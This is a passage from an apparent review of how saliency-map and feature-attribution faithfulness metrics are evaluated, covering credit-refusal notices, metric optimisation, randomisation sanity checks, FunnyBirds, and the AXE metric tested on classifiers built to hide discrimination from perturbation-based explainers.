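Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. Another of the eight, the prediction gap on important features, measures the size of the change in the prediction, regardless of direction. It would reward a map for ranking first a feature that counts strongly against the class, whereas AOPC can penalise the map for this.

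Max-sensitivity doesn't fit this form, because it compares two maps without using the model's score. It therefore measures a different property from AOPC, so a conflict between the two needs no special explanation. ROAR doesn't fit this form either, because it changes the model.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why faithfulness metrics might disagree. The metrics may be based on different ideas of faithfulness, apply the same idea to different claims, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They attribute most of the disagreement among the eight metrics to the second reason. Saliency maps come with no statement of what their numbers mean, so a reader could take them as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to select the most important features, and each reading needs a different test.

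The argument is convincing for the four-feature model, but the common form can't establish it for metrics in general. Both good and bad formulas of this type fit the form, so a faulty measurement of one claim looks the same as a sound measurement of another. For example, if black patches lower the score only by confusing the network, the functional still records the fall, although the evaluator meant to measure the loss of evidence. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill may change what a metric means in some settings and introduce measurement error in others.

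Their agreement about what faithfulness is also depends partly on which metrics they include. All eight score an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject that standard, and the table includes no metric based on theirs.

### Reasons for refusing credit

If the metrics test different claims, an evaluator has to decide which claim matters. Shanklin and colleagues try this with the US legal requirement that a lender who refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

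A reference profile close to the cut-off is fairly clearly the better choice. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and official guidance gives the example of comparing an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable.

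It is harder to settle how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

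Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. The table extends the example to three possible notices:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of separate effects | Fall if the applicant corrects both | Added risk if only these two remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and credit use | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
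| Credit use and late payments | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Short history and credit use have the largest separate effects, but correcting both lowers the score no more than correcting one. The score falls most when late payments are corrected together with either credit use or short history. A notice naming either of these pairs would score best on comprehensiveness, while the Shapley notice would score best on sufficiency. If the applicant's score is 6 above the cut-off, only the notice in the last row names corrections that would lead to approval.

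The law doesn't specify which of these notices a lender must send. Lenders must disclose the actual principal reasons, but the official guidance requires no particular method of selecting them, and lenders don't have to describe how a factor affected the decision. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination as well as to help applicants improve their position and correct errors. An official looking for discrimination may want to know which factors account for the refusal, while an applicant may want to know what to change. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the cut-off but leaves open how to treat interactions. They leave the choice of assessment and aggregation to future work.

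### Whether a stated purpose settles the conflict

Stating an explanation's purpose fully resolves some disagreements. If one person asks what an applicant should correct and another asks how the risk divides among the factors, their rankings can differ without either being wrong. Earlier reviews similarly recommend choosing metrics to suit the data and the application. Pereira and colleagues follow this advice and leave out metrics based on where a saliency map is bright, because tabular data has no spatial layout.

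In the credit case, however, much of the disagreement has only shifted from which metric is correct to which purpose should come first, and the law supports more than one purpose. This is still an improvement, because a regulator or a judge can weigh the interests of applicants and lenders but has no obvious way to choose between two formulas. But a developer who has already seen the scores can now manipulate the comparison by picking whichever purpose favours the preferred method, much as the evaluators in the example by Wickstrøm and colleagues could pick a fill. Stating the purpose and the settings before running the comparison would limit this.

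Knowing what an explanation will be used for doesn't correct measurement errors, such as rankings that change when a metric is rerun or scores that fall because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Many comparisons of attribution methods also aren't made for a particular user. A benchmark on ImageNet photographs, for example, has no applicant, lender or regulator whose needs could decide between deletion and insertion. It can show how the methods rank under each metric, but it gives little basis for naming an overall winner.

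## Whether a good score requires a correct explanation

If a metric can be computed for any saliency map, a computer can search for the map that scores best on it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) applies this search to comprehensiveness, which measures how the model's score changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how it changes when only those words are kept.

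### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable if someone can search directly for the saliency map that optimises it. They optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of words from none to all. This average equals ABPC, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves.

They used beam search, as Edin and colleagues later did for normalised AOPC, and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The map's values are just positions in the final ranking, shifted so that words that count against the prediction tend to get negative numbers.

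They tested it on a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
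| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also fast. When it kept only one partial ranking at a time, it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME, and still gave a difference of 0.697. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these two scores as the measure of quality has no reason to use another method.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested the search's maps on four metrics it had not optimised. The maps ranked first on one, the share of words that must be removed before the decision changes (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME), and were close to the best at finding a single word whose removal changes the decision. Their correlation with single-word removals was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527 and occlusion's guaranteed 1. A random ranking scored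 best on the fourth metric, which Zhou and Shah consider flawed. They also added noise to the rankings, in case the maps depended on a few chance removals. The search's scores worsened slightly faster than the other methods' but mostly stayed better.

These checks are weaker than they look because they all delete words and measure the same model's output, so if deletion gives misleading results, all of them are affected.

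### Definition or target

On one reading of these results, the best-scoring map is the explanation by definition. If a map is meant only to list the words in the order that most affects the score, the search finds the most accurate list available, and LIME approximates it. The metric then measures only how well a method optimises and no longer tests whether it explains the model.

Even on this reading, the definition is incomplete. The search has to put one feature first even when two are interchangeable, as in x₁·x₂. It also doesn't show how much more important one feature is than another, as Zhou and Shah acknowledge.

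On the other reading, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are only evidence about how the model works, and a search that maximizes them will favor explanations that score well even when the scores are misleading. Suppose x₂ is present in every real input, and the model outputs 0 when x₂ is blank only because no training input had x₂ blank. Blanking x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. The search puts x₂ first, with an AOPC of 0.67 compared with 0.50 for the other order. This order correctly describes the effect of blanking, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model treats this input differently from other real ones.

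Zhou and Shah's most informative test uses planted evidence. They gave the reviews random labels, then inserted words or replaced common ones according to the label, so that an accurate model had to use the planted words. If K words were planted, precision is the share of the map's top K words that are among them. All the methods except the gradient and integrated gradients found single inserted words almost perfectly. The harder cases separated the methods more:

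| Method | Sentence inserted, both classes | Sentence inserted, one class | Words replaced, both classes | Words replaced, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The search came first in only one of the four. The gradient, by far the worst of the real methods on the target metric, beat the search in another. So a better score on the target metric didn't reliably mean better recovery of the planted words. The planted words are also an imperfect answer key. If a model needs only "great" from an inserted sentence such as "This is a great movie!", a correct map would leave out the rest.

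Zhou and Shah also make the reverse argument, that any attribution method can be turned into a metric. The metric scores other maps by their distance from the method's own map, so the method itself gets a perfect score. They therefore recommend measuring whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as finding a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature. Their results are good evidence that direct search works well on short texts, but they don't settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the map is supposed to show.

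### Steep drops from many tiny effects

A search or an attribution method has far more room to exploit the model when the input is an image. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, a dog photograph lost most of its score when pixels were removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients, but it still looked almost intact. The researchers had filled the removed pixels by inpainting, so conspicuous blank patches can't explain the drop.

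Adversarial examples have been attributed to noisy gradients and to the number of pixels, since many small effects can add up. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image has a score of 10, and replacing any one pixel raises the score by 0.002 for half the pixels and lowers it by 0.002 for the other half. Replacing a random 10% of the pixels typically changes the score by about 0.14, because the effects nearly cancel. Replacing the same number of pixels, all chosen from the half that lowers the score, reduces it by about 10, to roughly zero, even though each replacement changes it by only 0.02% of its original value.

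In this example, a map that ranks those pixels first correctly identifies pixels whose replacement causes the drop. But it doesn't show which pattern the network normally recognises as a dog. The curve for integrated gradients levels off later, which suggests that its map missed part of that pattern.

The image looks "almost intact" to a person, but a network may rely on detail that people don't notice, so the example is better evidence that the map is incomplete than that it is wrong. The example also limits what Zhou and Shah's reassuring results show about images, because their sentences averaged 19 words, too few for thousands of tiny effects to accumulate. Their noise test wouldn't detect the problem either, because swapping neighbouring ranks among thousands of pixels that all lower the score changes almost nothing.

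### Randomising the model

A more basic question is whether a map depends on what the model has learned at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by destroying the learned weights:

1. Compute the map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
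4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A saliency map that hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised can't be explaining anything the network learned. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised them.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. On the image classifier Inception-v3, guided backpropagation's maps barely changed, however many layers were randomized.

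For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise. Yeh and colleagues saw the same pattern after randomising only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The correlation for integrated gradients was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without, compared with 0.13 and 0.28 for their own map, which was optimised for infidelity under square removal.

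Neither max-sensitivity nor a removal curve can replace the randomisation check. A map that always shows the same bright spot gets a perfect max-sensitivity, but it is also the same for an untrained network. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation check, yet it clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a removal test that replaced patches with a blurred copy of the image. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports this result. If guided backpropagation's maps really are nearly the same for an untrained network, the untrained network's maps would probably also produce steep curves when tested on the trained one.

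Binder and colleagues conclude instead that the randomisation check is a poor way to rank methods. The structural similarity index, a common measure of similarity, depends on how far two maps vary together. Maps of fresh random noise don't vary together, so they get a nearly perfect result on the check while explaining nothing. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

A correct map may also stay similar when the top layers are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it has no effect on the network's output whatever the weights above them are, so it should get zero both before and after. In a ResNet, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the originals.

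The choice of images matters as well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that when a photograph contains one centred object, the maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of example maps, and it doesn't help someone with an ordinary classifier whose maps look the same after its weights are randomised.

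The check is therefore most useful for detecting a method whose maps don't depend on the model. Passing it is weak evidence that a map is correct, since noise also passes.

### A model that reads the caption

Tests with a known answer can also show that a map highlights the wrong thing. Yeh and colleagues built images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained two models, both more than 95% accurate. In the first model's training data, the picture and caption always agreed, and the model learned to use the picture. In the second's, they often swapped the picture for one of the wrong class, so the model learned to use the caption. They confirmed this by showing each model only one half of the image at a time. The second model was 98% accurate with the caption alone and no better than chance with the picture alone.

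Sixteen people then saw images with their predictions and maps, and had to say which half the model relied on. Each did eight tasks, one for every combination of two models and four kinds of map:

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

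Each kind of map received 32 answers, so these percentages correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct. The first three results are indistinguishable from guessing. Yeh and colleagues say that infidelity generally agreed with human accuracy, but among the first three maps that agreement depends on differences of a single answer. The optimised map's 28 correct answers are far too many to be luck.

This result is narrower than it seems, because the perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image. Yeh and colleagues chose them knowing that the caption filled one half. The optimised map therefore only had to show how far the score falls when each half is removed, which is almost the same thing the participants had to work out. Occlusion with two large patches would have measured this too. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a caption detector when the caption's location isn't known,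 but someone would still have to suspect the caption first.

Infidelity is also zero for any map whose contributions add up correctly within each half, however they are distributed there, so even a speckled map that people might find unreadable can get a perfect score. The study is good evidence that a map tailored to the right question can help people, but much weaker evidence that low infidelity makes a map helpful in general.

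### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. An evaluator can remove a meaningful part of the bird rather than a patch of pixels, for example by rendering the same bird without its beak, and see how far the model's score falls.

The researchers randomly removed up to five parts from the birds in half of the training images so that the models would be familiar with incomplete birds. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so they trained the models to accept every species that matched the remaining parts. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar images without a fill or a separate copy of the model.

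Their correctness test adds up a map's values over each part and compares the ranking of the five parts with the ranking of the falls in score. They rescale the rank correlation so that 0.5 means no relationship. The table converts their scores back to ordinary correlations:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
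| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Other tests checked whether maps highlighted enough of the important parts without including irrelevant ones, and whether maps for different species highlighted the right parts. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.86 and 0.98 out of 1 on these tests, though its correlation was only 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either existing methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably show their relative importance, or a map is too simple a summary of the model. LIME's zero for correctness isn't meaningful, because its maps only marked regions as important or unimportant, which left no ranking to test.

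The "ground truth" here is the effect of removing one part at a time, so an explanation made by occluding whole parts would get a perfect score by construction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. If a network can recognise a species from either its beak or its tail, removing only one has little effect, and the test would penalise a map that gave both credit.

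It is also uncertain how well the results transfer to photographs. Hesse and colleagues argue that methods should at least be able to explain models trained on such a controlled dataset, and they recommend testing on natural images as well. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, but these changed little because the networks learned to ignore them. Even on the same birds, though, the rankings differ between networks. Grad-CAM came first on VGG-16 and third on ResNet-50, where the methods differ so little that another training run might reorder them.

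One finding does carry over to photographs, since the common methods also had low correlations on a ResNet-50 in the same researchers' later patch-deletion benchmark. A poor result on the birds is therefore a useful warning, but ranking first there is weak evidence that a method will be the best on photographs.

### Recovering predictions from the data

A recent proposal avoids both removal and planted answers. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, use a metric called AXE, which scores a map by how well its top features recover the model's predictions. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons.) For each row in a table of data:

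1. Take the n features that the map ranks highest, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k rows most similar to this one on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for this row from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

AXE is the share of rows for which the prediction is right. Its main feature is that it never creates an altered input. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation of how a model treats real people shouldn't depend on how it treats artificial inputs. They also object that the choice of perturbation can favour a particular method, as it can with infidelity.

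Their test uses models built to deceive. On realistic data, the models decide by race or gender alone. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, they switch to a harmless feature, the foil, so the explanation hides the discrimination. Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand that named a single feature, then checked whether each metric preferred the protected feature to the foil. The prediction gap measures how far the output changes when the named feature is perturbed. Four of the ten models are shown here:

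| Data and method attacked | AXE, protected feature | AXE, foil | Prediction gap, protected feature | Prediction gap, foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, LIME | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| German credit, SHAP | 0.990 | 0.690 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), SHAP | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.103 | 0.000 |

AXE scored the right feature higher for all ten models. The prediction gap failed for three, and a companion metric that perturbs unimportant features failed for seven. This is convincing evidence that a model can be designed to make perturbation metrics fail. But the test is easy for AXE, because each model's decisions on real data depend on one feature, so rows with the same value for that feature nearly always get the same prediction.

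AXE can score an incorrect explanation above a correct one when features interact. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the model outputs 1 if they differ. A third feature, x₃, matches the output 80% of the time, but the model ignores it. With n = 1, a map that ranks x₃ first scores about 0.8, while one that ranks x₁ or x₂ first scores about 0.5. Setting n = 2 fixes this example, but the evaluator would need to know how many features interact.

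A map can also be built to score well on AXE without being correct. Suppose a model gives each of two outputs half the time, and there are ten irrelevant features whose neighbours each predict the output correctly with a probability of one half. If their errors are independent, at least one of the ten will be right for 99.9% of the rows. A map that always highlights a correct one scores almost 1 without showing anything the model uses. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a related problem called label leakage, where a method that knows the class selects features that make that class look more likely than it is. Rawal and colleagues' printed algorithm also doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours, so every map would score 1 with k = 1 and no repeated values.

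An evaluation that stays within the data can fail to show which inputs a model uses, even when nobody is trying to cheat. In the example of two sensors that always agree, AXE gives both the same score because they predict the output equally well. Changing one sensor's reading by itself would show which one the model uses, but AXE avoids such artificial inputs.
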